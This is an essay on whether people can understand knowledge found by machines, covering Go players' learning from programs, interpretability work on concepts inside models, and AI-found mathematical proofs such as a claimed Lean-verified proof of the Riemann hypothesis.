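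The timing of improvements in Go suggests that watching a machine play is less useful than being able to try moves against it. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) describes a study by Choi and colleagues in which the quality of players' decisions stayed fairly stable until early 2017, when a strong program became freely available. By then, players had been able to study AlphaGo's games against Lee for most of a year, but the free program let them try their own moves and see how it replied. The gain in quality exceeded half a percentage point within a year and levelled off at about two points, with younger players improving considerably more than older ones.

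Bilalić and colleagues also describe an approximate control group, which the chess study lacked. Korean Go players serving in the army had no access to the new program and did not improve significantly, while their peers outside the army did. Military service might also have left them less time to practice, but that would more easily explain a decline than a failure to improve when their peers suddenly did.

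People did not catch up with the machines. According to Lantz's *go lives*, the program FineArt wins about 90% of its casual games against professionals, even when it gives them a two-stone head start, worth 18 or 19 points.

### Did players learn reasons or copy moves?

A Go player could improve by memorising what a program does without understanding why it works. Brinkmann and colleagues (2022), in *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, point to a steep increase since 2017 in agreement between human and machine moves, and suggest that people may be copying AI's solutions. In their own experiment, people solved a planning task in chains, each person seeing the previous one's solution. An algorithm's solution helped the people who came straight after it, but the gain soon disappeared further down the chain. Go professionals may have kept their gains because they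 can consult the program again when they forget.

But memorising can't take a Go player very far, because an opponent will soon play a move outside the memorised sequence and the player must then answer without help. Shin and colleagues also found improvement in moves that differed from the program's choice. Copying doesn't easily explain this, although a player might have taken some of those moves from a different program.

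Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, studied how players handle whole positions. They used the program KataGo to estimate who would end up owning each point on the board. They then had it place a stone at random and recorded which groups of stones and disputed areas became more or less secure together. They say a position has high *tension* when many parts of the board depend strongly on one another, so that a single move can affect all of them.

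Among amateurs, tension falls as skill rises, because beginners get into tangled local fights. Among professionals, it stayed roughly constant from 1980 to 2007, rose from 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then settled above its pre-2008 level. Professionals now leave more of the board unresolved, almost as much as the programs do. They also make more mistakes as the fights build up, while programs seem not to. Cerioli and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to people's limited working memory, which is plausible, but they did not measure any player's memory.

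The increase in tension began eight years before AlphaGo's victory. Cerioli and colleagues note that this coincides with an earlier generation of programs, but those programs still needed large head starts to beat professionals, so professionals probably had little to learn from them. Something else must explain at least part of the early rise. AI is a better explanation for the later surge. A style that depends on keeping several fights open is hard to copy one move at a time, so the later surge is also some evidence that players learned more than a list of moves.

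Beheim's study of 118,348 games played since 1600 suggests that there was less to relearn than many players thought. After losing to AlphaGo in 2017, Ke Jie, then the world's top player, said that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go" (Gobet and Sala, 2019, *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*). But Beheim compared each year's opening moves with the previous year's and found that AI's arrival caused only a brief jump in how much openings changed, in 2018. The main families of openings stayed the same. AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, also found standard corner sequences that people had already discovered (*Learning to Play*, 2026), though it later favoured different ones.

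Beheim looked mainly at the first two moves of each game, where there is little room for a new idea. Even so, it would be surprising for machines with a completely different understanding of Go to choose so many of our openings.

None of these Go studies asked players to explain what they had learned. The game records are mostly evidence of only one of the five capabilities that Barrett and colleagues look for, reasoning about positions. A better test would be to show professionals unfamiliar positions, ask them which move the program will choose and why, and then change one stone they said was important. Players who understood the move should be able to predict whether the program will still choose it.

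### Move 37

The best-known machine move in Go is move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee. It was a *shoulder hit*, a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone to press it towards the edge of the board. Players normally did this on the fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo did it on the fifth, which traditionally seemed to concede too much territory along the side. *Language Has Two Parameters* (2026) gives the estimate that a human professional would have chosen the move about one time in ten thousand. According to one answer to a LessWrong question, *what was so great about move 37*, the commentators first suspected a misclick, then didn't understand the move, then called it bad, and finally were impressed.

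People may be able to understand a move even if they would be unlikely to choose it. An expert may reject a good move because it breaks a rule that usually works. In this case, the rule was about how much territory to concede. To learn the move, players need to revise that rule, but they don't need a new way of thinking.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) makes a similar distinction, using the philosopher Margaret Boden's account of creativity. It classes Move 37 as *exploratory* creativity, which finds something new within an existing set of concepts. People who learn the move still think in terms of territory, influence and groups of stones. The move is therefore a better example of something people overlooked than of something they can't grasp.

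### Strategies with no short explanation

Li (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics*, draws the opposite conclusion from Move 37. The argument runs as follows:

1. Any physical mind has a limited supply of energy, so there is a limit to how complex a change it can take in as a single step.
2. To understand a strategy, a person must break it into steps that each fall below the human limit.
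3. Some strategies have no such breakdown.
4. People could check that such a strategy wins, and could memorise it, but could never understand why it works.

Li calls this a "Check-but-never-Know" asymmetry. The second step resembles how people explain a move through a chain of smaller points, and the conclusion follows if the third step is true. But Li's only evidence that Move 37 can't be broken down this way is that experts at first thought it was a mistake.

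The energy limit is also far too generous to matter here. Li uses Landauer's principle, which gives the least energy needed to erase one bit of information. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules. A brain that runs on 20 watts could therefore erase up to

20 / (3 × 10<sup>−21</sup>) ≈ 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> bits per second.

Each move in Go picks one of at most 361 points, which takes fewer than nine bits, so a record of a 250-move game takes about 2,100 bits. The limit set by the laws of heat therefore doesn't prevent people from understanding a Go strategy. People's measured rate of about 10 bits per second might matter, but it comes from how brains happen to work.

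Another problem is that Li's measure of complexity ignores the time a computation takes. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of something is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A short program could find the best move in any Go position by trying every possible continuation, so the best move is always simple by this measure, even though the program would not finish in the lifetime of the universe.

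A weaker version of the argument survives these objections, because some Go moves may have no short explanation. If such moves are common, professionals should keep failing to predict certain kinds of move even after years of study with the program that plays them. FineArt's wins with a two-stone handicap fit this, but they would also occur if people understood the program's ideas and calculated less accurately. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that models can now explain their actions in English, which allows another test. If the explanations are good, players who read them should improve more than players who see only the moves.

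### New words for machine concepts

Language models handle far more subjects than chess programs do, so they might contain, in many areas, concepts that people lack. Schut and colleagues note that describing a new concept in ordinary words will make it sound like an old one. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim, a co-author of the chess study, argue that people and machines will need to invent words for each other's concepts.

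Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim create such a word by adding it to a model's vocabulary and adjusting only the numbers that represent it until putting the word in a prompt has the effect they want. They made one word that controls how long answers are and another that makes them more varied. In a follow-up, Hewitt and colleagues asked models to explain words like these. Some explanations contained ordinary words that seemed unrelated to the intended meaning but had a similar effect on the model.

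These experiments show that people can teach a machine a new word for something they already have in mind. Using a new word to teach people a concept that only the machine had is still a proposal. A word alone would probably not be enough, since a student can learn to say "tensor" in a second but may need months of examples to understand it. The grandmasters improved from examples without any new words, so examples may matter more.

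### Concepts that people cannot represent

In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) separate ideas that people were unlikely to think of, but can understand once someone states them, from *xeno-representations*, which are distinctions inside a model for which no adequate human concept exists. Move 37 is an example of the first kind.

One proposed way to look for concepts in a model that human terms don't capture starts with finding a pattern inside the model that recurs reliably across many inputs. Researchers would then strengthen or suppress the pattern and check that the model's behaviour changes consistently. If every attempt to describe the pattern in human terms still worked badly, it would be a candidate for such a concept. This method could show that a pattern is real and important before anyone knows what it means.

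Pierucci and colleagues also explain why researchers might have missed such patterns. Most researchers start with a human concept, such as deception or sentiment, and look for something in the model that matches it, so they will mostly find familiar concepts even if the model also contains unfamiliar ones. This criticism is fair, and Schut and colleagues partly address it by starting from AlphaZero's choices instead of human labels.

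Pierucci and colleagues' mathematical argument is weaker. It uses the same reasoning from Cantor as Wolpert's worry about real numbers: an infinite set of internal states can be divided up in more ways than there are finite descriptions. But they acknowledge that most of these divisions are not meaningful for the model, and that a real network has a finite number of states. The argument allows for xeno-representations but doesn't show that any exist. The paper's examples are hypothetical, such as a single pattern that responds to a deceptive promise, an unexpected turn in a piece of music and a late exception to a legal rule.

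Even a confirmed case in which no adequate human concept exists might show only a conceptual gap, meaning that nobody has formed the concept yet. Cognitive closure would require that no human could ever form it. If researchers fail to name a pattern this year, either could be the reason.

The chess study suggests a way to tell them apart. Researchers could show people hundreds of texts, tell them which ones activate the pattern, and test whether they can predict its response to new texts. If people learned to do this and could use the distinction in other tasks, then teaching could close this gap in their understanding. If they kept failing after years of practice, while another neural network learned the distinction from the same examples, that would be the kind of case pessimists need.

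## Proofs found by machines and whether people can understand them

A computer can establish that a proof is correct before anyone understands it. If experts then fail to follow the proof, the reason isn't a mistake in it. This makes mathematics a cleaner test of human understanding than Go, where a professional who can't see the point of a program's move doesn't know for certain that the move is good, because a stronger program might reject it.

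### Checking without understanding

About a hundred years ago, the German mathematician David Hilbert defined proof without reference to understanding. Under his definition, as given by Nesterov (2026) in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, a proof is a list of formal statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from two earlier ones. If one line is *P* and another is "if *P*, then *Q*", a later line may be *Q*. A clerk can check this step by comparing the shapes of the symbols, without knowing what *P* and *Q* mean. The man in Searle's room could check a proof of any length this way without learning any mathematics.

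Mathematicians like to boast that Hilbert's rules for writing proofs make their subject completely objective. Nesterov calls the boast "a convenient lie" and knows of no mathematician who has ever submitted a paper that follows those rules. Mathematicians write for readers who can fill in the gaps, which can take years. In 2013 Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the first version had problems, and the repaired argument grew to more than 500 pages. A computer check confirmed it only in November 2026.

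### Four colours

Mathematicians have argued about proofs that nobody can read since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map, if countries that share a border must differ. An easier result, that six colours are enough, shows how the method works:

1. Every map has a country with at most five neighbours.
2. Shrink that country to a point, which leaves a smaller map.
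3. If six colours are enough for the smaller map, put the country back. Its neighbours use at most five colours, so one is free.
4. So any map that needed seven colours would lead to a smaller map that also needed seven, and so on down to a map of six countries, which can't need seven.

With only four colours the third step fails, because a country's neighbours may already use all four. Appel and Haken therefore replaced the single country with a list of nearly two thousand arrangements of countries, and showed that any smallest exception to the theorem must contain at least one of them. They then used about 1,200 hours of computer time to show that each arrangement could be shrunk and put back in much the same way.

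The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem was not a proof in the traditional sense, because nobody could *survey* it (read it through and see that it works). He thought that accepting it meant allowing something like experiment into mathematics. Another philosopher, Paul Teller, replied that people need to survey a proof to find out whether it is correct, but that being surveyable isn't part of what makes it a proof.

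The mathematician William Thurston attributed the controversy to "a continuing desire for human understanding of a proof" and thought it had little to do with doubt. *On proof and progress in mathematics in the age of generative LLMs* (Ng, 2026) quotes at length from his 1994 essay, where he makes this argument. Thurston compared the reaction to that of beginners who have a computer print the first 10,000 primes and then find that they didn't want the list. In his view, mathematicians exist to help people understand mathematics, and theorems are only part of that work.

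In the 1990s other mathematicians cut the list to 633 arrangements, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof that a computer could check from start to finish. People still can't go through all the cases themselves, but they understand the strategy well and could check any one arrangement. The obstacle is how much one person can take in rather than an idea that nobody can grasp.

### Seventeen million lines

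The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was much harder to understand. The hypothesis concerns the *zeta function*, which encodes how the primes are distributed. Each point where the function equals zero adds a wave to the number of primes below *x*. The wave grows roughly like *x*<sup>*b*</sup>, where *b* is a number called the zero's real part. The hypothesis says that *b* is always 1/2, apart from some well-understood exceptions. When *x* is a trillion, *x*<sup>1/2</sup> is a million, but a zero with *b* = 3/4 would add a wave about a thousand times larger.

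On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's AI model Claude and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. It had 175,187 files and about 17 million lines, and came with a four-page note instead of a paper. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge admitted in the note that he had not mastered large parts of the argument. Claude and Alpöge had drafted a prose version, but it ran past 250,000 pages and Alpöge decided not to publish it. The length of the prose version surprised the mathematician Thomas Bloom more than the claim to have a proof.

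The next day, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics. The certificate rests on four conditions:

- The formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis.
- The code compiles without errors.
- The code proves that statement and not a different one.
- Several independent checking programs accept the proof.

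Two of those programs come with proofs that they can't accept a false proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that another program accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

People had to read only a little, mainly for the first condition. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through the roughly twenty lines a person must understand to trust the result, and one clause shows why that reading matters. The zeta function has no value at 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Lean's version has an arbitrary one there, about −0.977. An early formal statement of the hypothesis made no exception for 1. If the arbitrary value had been 0, that statement would have been false for a reason unrelated to primes. Two mathematicians spotted the danger, and the statement now excludes 1.

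So within about a day people had excellent grounds for believing the theorem but very little idea why it was true. They could also start using it. In 1976 the computer scientist Gary Miller devised a fast test for prime numbers that was guaranteed to be right only if a generalised form of the hypothesis held. Alpöge's release proves that form too. With a later refinement, the test can determine whether a 100-digit number is prime in at most about 106,000 rounds of a simple calculation, and people can run it without knowing anything about the proof.

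### Did the theorem need such a long proof?

Formal proofs can be enormous even when people understand the mathematics well. Earlier in 2026, Claude translated the 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean code (Udinmwen, 2026). Specialists have understood the printed proof since the 1990s. It relies on thousands of pages of other people's work, most of which the code also has to prove. The number of lines is therefore a poor measure of how hard an argument is to understand.

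Volunteers tried to trim the Riemann proof. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that the final argument took up only 6.6% of the proof. The rest built the tools it needed, including established theories that nobody had yet added to Lean's library. Automatically deleting unused code would have removed at most about 8%, and the trimmed version never compiled. At that point, it seemed that the proof might need most of its length.

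On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a complete rewrite of the proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes two editions of the rewrite, a readable one of about 300,000 lines and a compact one of about 76,000. Rubinstein checked that the compact edition proves the same five theorems as the original. The compact edition is less than 1/200 of the original's length, so over 99% of that length came from the way Claude had found the proof and written it down. Maier reports that Alpöge had predicted others would massively simplify the argument.

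Assuming 40 characters a line, a person reading ten characters a second for five hours a day would need about ten years to read the original proof and 17 days to read the compact edition. These estimates cover only reading the symbols, not understanding them, but 17 days is at least a feasible start.

Some theorems have only long proofs. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that no program can decide whether any given statement has a proof. If a formula could take the length of any theorem and give a limit on the length of its shortest proof, a program could decide this by checking every possible text up to that limit. So no such formula exists, and some fairly short theorems must have no proof that anyone could read, or that any machine could find by reasoning within the same axioms. Nothing suggests that the Riemann hypothesis is one of them, and 76,000 lines is only an upper limit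 on the length of its shortest proof.

### Explaining the Riemann proof

Mathematicians began writing guides within a day. *How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together* (2026) reduces the argument to three steps:

1. A certain sum over primes stays below roughly *x*<sup>1/2</sup> throughout some very long stretches of numbers, each running from a number *Y* to *Y*<sup>3/2</sup> (from a million to a billion, for example). There are such stretches as far out as anyone cares to go.
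2. A zero with *b* greater than 1/2 would eventually push the sum over that limit somewhere in one of the stretches, so there is no such zero.
3. Zeros come in pairs on either side of 1/2, so there are none with *b* less than 1/2 either, apart from the known exceptions.

Number theorists already understood arguments like the second and third steps. Nearly all the difficulty is in the first step. Maier reports that the method comes from one that S. A. Stepanov used on a simpler, related problem, and that Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea for adapting it.

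The fullest account so far is Rubinstein's working draft, written with the help of three AI systems. It grew from 164 pages on 21 November to 265 the next day. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality and works through the simplest case in full. It doesn't prove the inequality, but reduces it to thirteen further assumptions. The Lean code does prove the inequality, so only the explanation is incomplete.

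Even sorting the original files was difficult. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap* uses a classifier to guess each file's area of mathematics, and its guesses match a language model's reading only about half the time. When Maier wrote on 23 November, nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from start to finish. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) adds that the proof was too long and rough for anyone to tell whether it contained ideas useful elsewhere.

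This is hardly surprising after two weeks, since specialists often take longer than that to read an ordinary paper. It would be worrying if it were still true in ten years.

A proof written by a person may offer a second route to understanding. Months before Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Maria Masullo shared a draft proof of about 900 pages, written without AI. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Masullo himself says the draft is far from ready and has a number of problems. If he can repair it, it will show that people could have found a proof unaided.

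### Machine proofs that people have absorbed

People have already digested several other results that machines found first, and the work involved differed a good deal from one to the next.

The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, is about maps that move points according to polynomial formulas. One such map sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + *y*², *y*), and another, which sends (*u*, *v*) to (*u* − *v*², *v*), undoes it. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches a small region, and for the first map it is 1 everywhere. The conjecture was that a polynomial map can be undone by another polynomial map whenever its determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere.

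A single polynomial map with a constant, nonzero Jacobian determinant is enough to refute the Jacobian conjecture if it sends two different points to the same place, because such a map can't be reversed. A counterexample found with the AI model Fable showed that the conjecture fails in three or more dimensions. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it. It was harder to understand how anyone could have thought of such a map.

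Experts had more work to do on the unit distance problem. In 1946, Paul Erdős conjectured a limit on how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. An OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by exceeding that limit, using tools from algebraic number theory that mathematicians had developed for quite different purposes. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) describes how nine mathematicians checked the argument and published an explanation on the day of OpenAI's announcement. They had to discuss, simplify and improve the model's version before other people could easily build on it.

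OpenAI's large batch of results on 6 October included a proof of the *quasi-Riemann hypothesis*, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported less than two weeks later that human experts had worked through the proof. It contained no new concepts, although mathematicians had long expected a proof to need some. Alexander Dunn, one of the number theorists who studied it, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł had pioneered some of its techniques, so they were unusually well prepared to understand it.

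The most recent of these cases is a conjecture that Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis made in 2009 about formulas that turn a long list of coin flips into a number between 0 and 1. They conjectured that if such a formula is fairly simple and its result varies a lot, at least one flip must noticeably influence the result. The average of 100 flips fits the conjecture because, although each flip has little influence, the average hardly varies. When a quantum computer reads only a few items of data, a simple formula of this kind gives the probability that it answers "yes". An ordinary computer can therefore estimate that probability on most inputs by reading the influential items one after another, without needing to read exponentially more items than the quantum computer does.

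In November 2026, a research system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence found a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture on the third day of a run. The proof assistant Lean accepted it. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!*, published the same month, Aaronson reports that human experts have gone through the proof and understood it.

These examples have a selection effect, because people write about the proofs they managed to understand. Quanta Magazine presents the quasi-Riemann proof as an exception among recent AI proofs, most of which experts had not yet worked through. That could be because the others are harder or just less interesting, and hundreds of results arriving on one day would have been too many for the available readers in any case. Still, the proofs that experts have understood include some of the most important results. If machines usually reasoned in ways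 that people can't follow, we would not expect experts to have understood these so quickly.

### What counts as a proof

De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must be intelligible and shareable. Its special value, they say, is that a person can in principle go through it alone, without taking anyone's word for the theorem. The Jacobian counterexample easily passes this test, but the Riemann proof, as Alpöge released it, does not.

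Some proofs that people wrote might also be beyond any one person's understanding. Mathematicians relied for decades on the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof is spread over tens of thousands of pages. According to Quanta Magazine, no human had fully understood it. Each specialist trusted others for most of it. When the startup Axiom Math turned it into a formal proof in 2026, the company reported 96 errors in 47 published papers, all of them correctable. Someone with a good computer can now rerun the check, trusting the checking program instead of the original specialists.

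It seems clearer to say that the Lean code proves the Riemann hypothesis but doesn't explain why it is true. If a proof also had to be understood, perhaps by a community together rather than by any one person, the code might count as a proof once somebody had explained it, even though its correctness wouldn't have changed.

By Hilbert's definition, nothing is missing from the Riemann proof, which is about right for someone testing whether a number is prime. But a checker only checks what somebody has written down. Park describes an automated attempt to put the unit distance result into Lean that filled the gaps with placeholders. Lean accepted their form, but they proved nothing. Another team completed the formalization only by assuming the two deepest results the argument needed. People who knew the mathematics could see the problem in each case.

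A checked proof may also be no help with the next problem. Idrissi (2026) argues in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* that knowing a statement is true can be enormously valuable by itself, but that the work isn't done until someone understands what makes it true. This middle position fits the cases better than either extreme. The Riemann hypothesis is settled, but mathematicians still have most of the work of understanding it to do.

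### What understanding adds

In the 1980s, Stan Letovsky recorded programmers thinking aloud as they maintained software. In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (2026), he suggests that understanding a program is largely a matter of recognising familiar patterns, or *motifs*, in it, and that the same may be true of proofs. Replacing each motif with its name shortens a proof, and the resulting length roughly measures how comprehensible the proof is.

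For example, you can add the numbers from 1 to 100 by doing 99 additions. You can also notice that 1 + 100, 2 + 99 and so on all make 101, and that there are 50 such pairs, so the total is 50 × 101 = 5,050. The second method is much shorter because it uses a repeated pattern. Someone who sees the pattern can also add the numbers from 1 to 1,000 in their head (500 × 1,001 = 500,500), while someone who did the 99 additions would have to do 900 more.

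The two editions of the Riemann proof complicate this idea. Sernau and colleagues needed four times as many lines for the edition they meant people to read as for the compact one. Shortening the proof more than 200-fold also didn't enable anyone to explain it the next day. Letovsky measures length relative to a shared library of known concepts, but Lean's library contains much more than any one reader knows. Like the chunks in memory experiments, motifs help only people who have already learned them. Dunn and Radziwiłł already knew many of the motifs in the quasi-Riemann proof, which is probably a large part of why it took them days rather than years.

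The mathematician David Bessis doubts that theorems were ever the main point of mathematics. Bessis (2026) argues in *The fall of the theorem economy* that mathematicians reward people for proving hard theorems, although much of the real work is finding the right concepts. In one example, from an unpublished paper, the theorem was straightforward to state and prove once the definitions were right, but Bessis never wrote out the hundreds of pages of routine preliminaries. Bessis understood why the result was true but had no complete proof, which is the reverse of the Riemann case.

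The quasi-Riemann proof partly supports Bessis. A machine settled a major question with concepts people already had, so proving a famous theorem is no longer good evidence that someone has found a new way of thinking. For the same reason, the wave of machine proofs in 2026 doesn't show that machines have concepts people lack. However, a proof can contain a new concept that only later readers recognise, as happened with Saccheri's geometry. If the Riemann proof contains one, mathematicians will probably have to study the proof closely to find it.

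### What a ceiling would look like

A proof that nobody understands is weak evidence of a limit on human understanding if it is long, badly written or very recent, because any of these may explain the failure. Stronger evidence would be a short, well-explained proof that able specialists still could not grasp after years of work.

Mathematicians have already struggled to judge a proof they could not understand. In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki posted four papers, about 500 pages in total, that claimed to prove the abc conjecture, which relates the sums of whole numbers to their prime factors. Experts spent years on them, and most could not follow the central argument. In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix concluded that a key step was not justified, but Mochizuki rejected their conclusion. Readers could not tell from their own confusion whether the mathematics was too deep for them or wrong. If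 a computer had already verified the argument, they could have ruled out an error.

Suppose specialists could recite every step of a checked proof but could not predict which changes to the theorem would break it, or use its method on a related problem. The proof might rest on an idea they could not understand, or it might contain no general idea, only a large number of facts that happen to fit together, as many of the cases in the proof of the four colour theorem seem to. Giving the proof to an AI that had not seen it would help distinguish these possibilities. If the AI could soon use the method on related problems, but its best explanations did not help the specialists do the same, people would have good reason to think they had reached a limit of their understanding.
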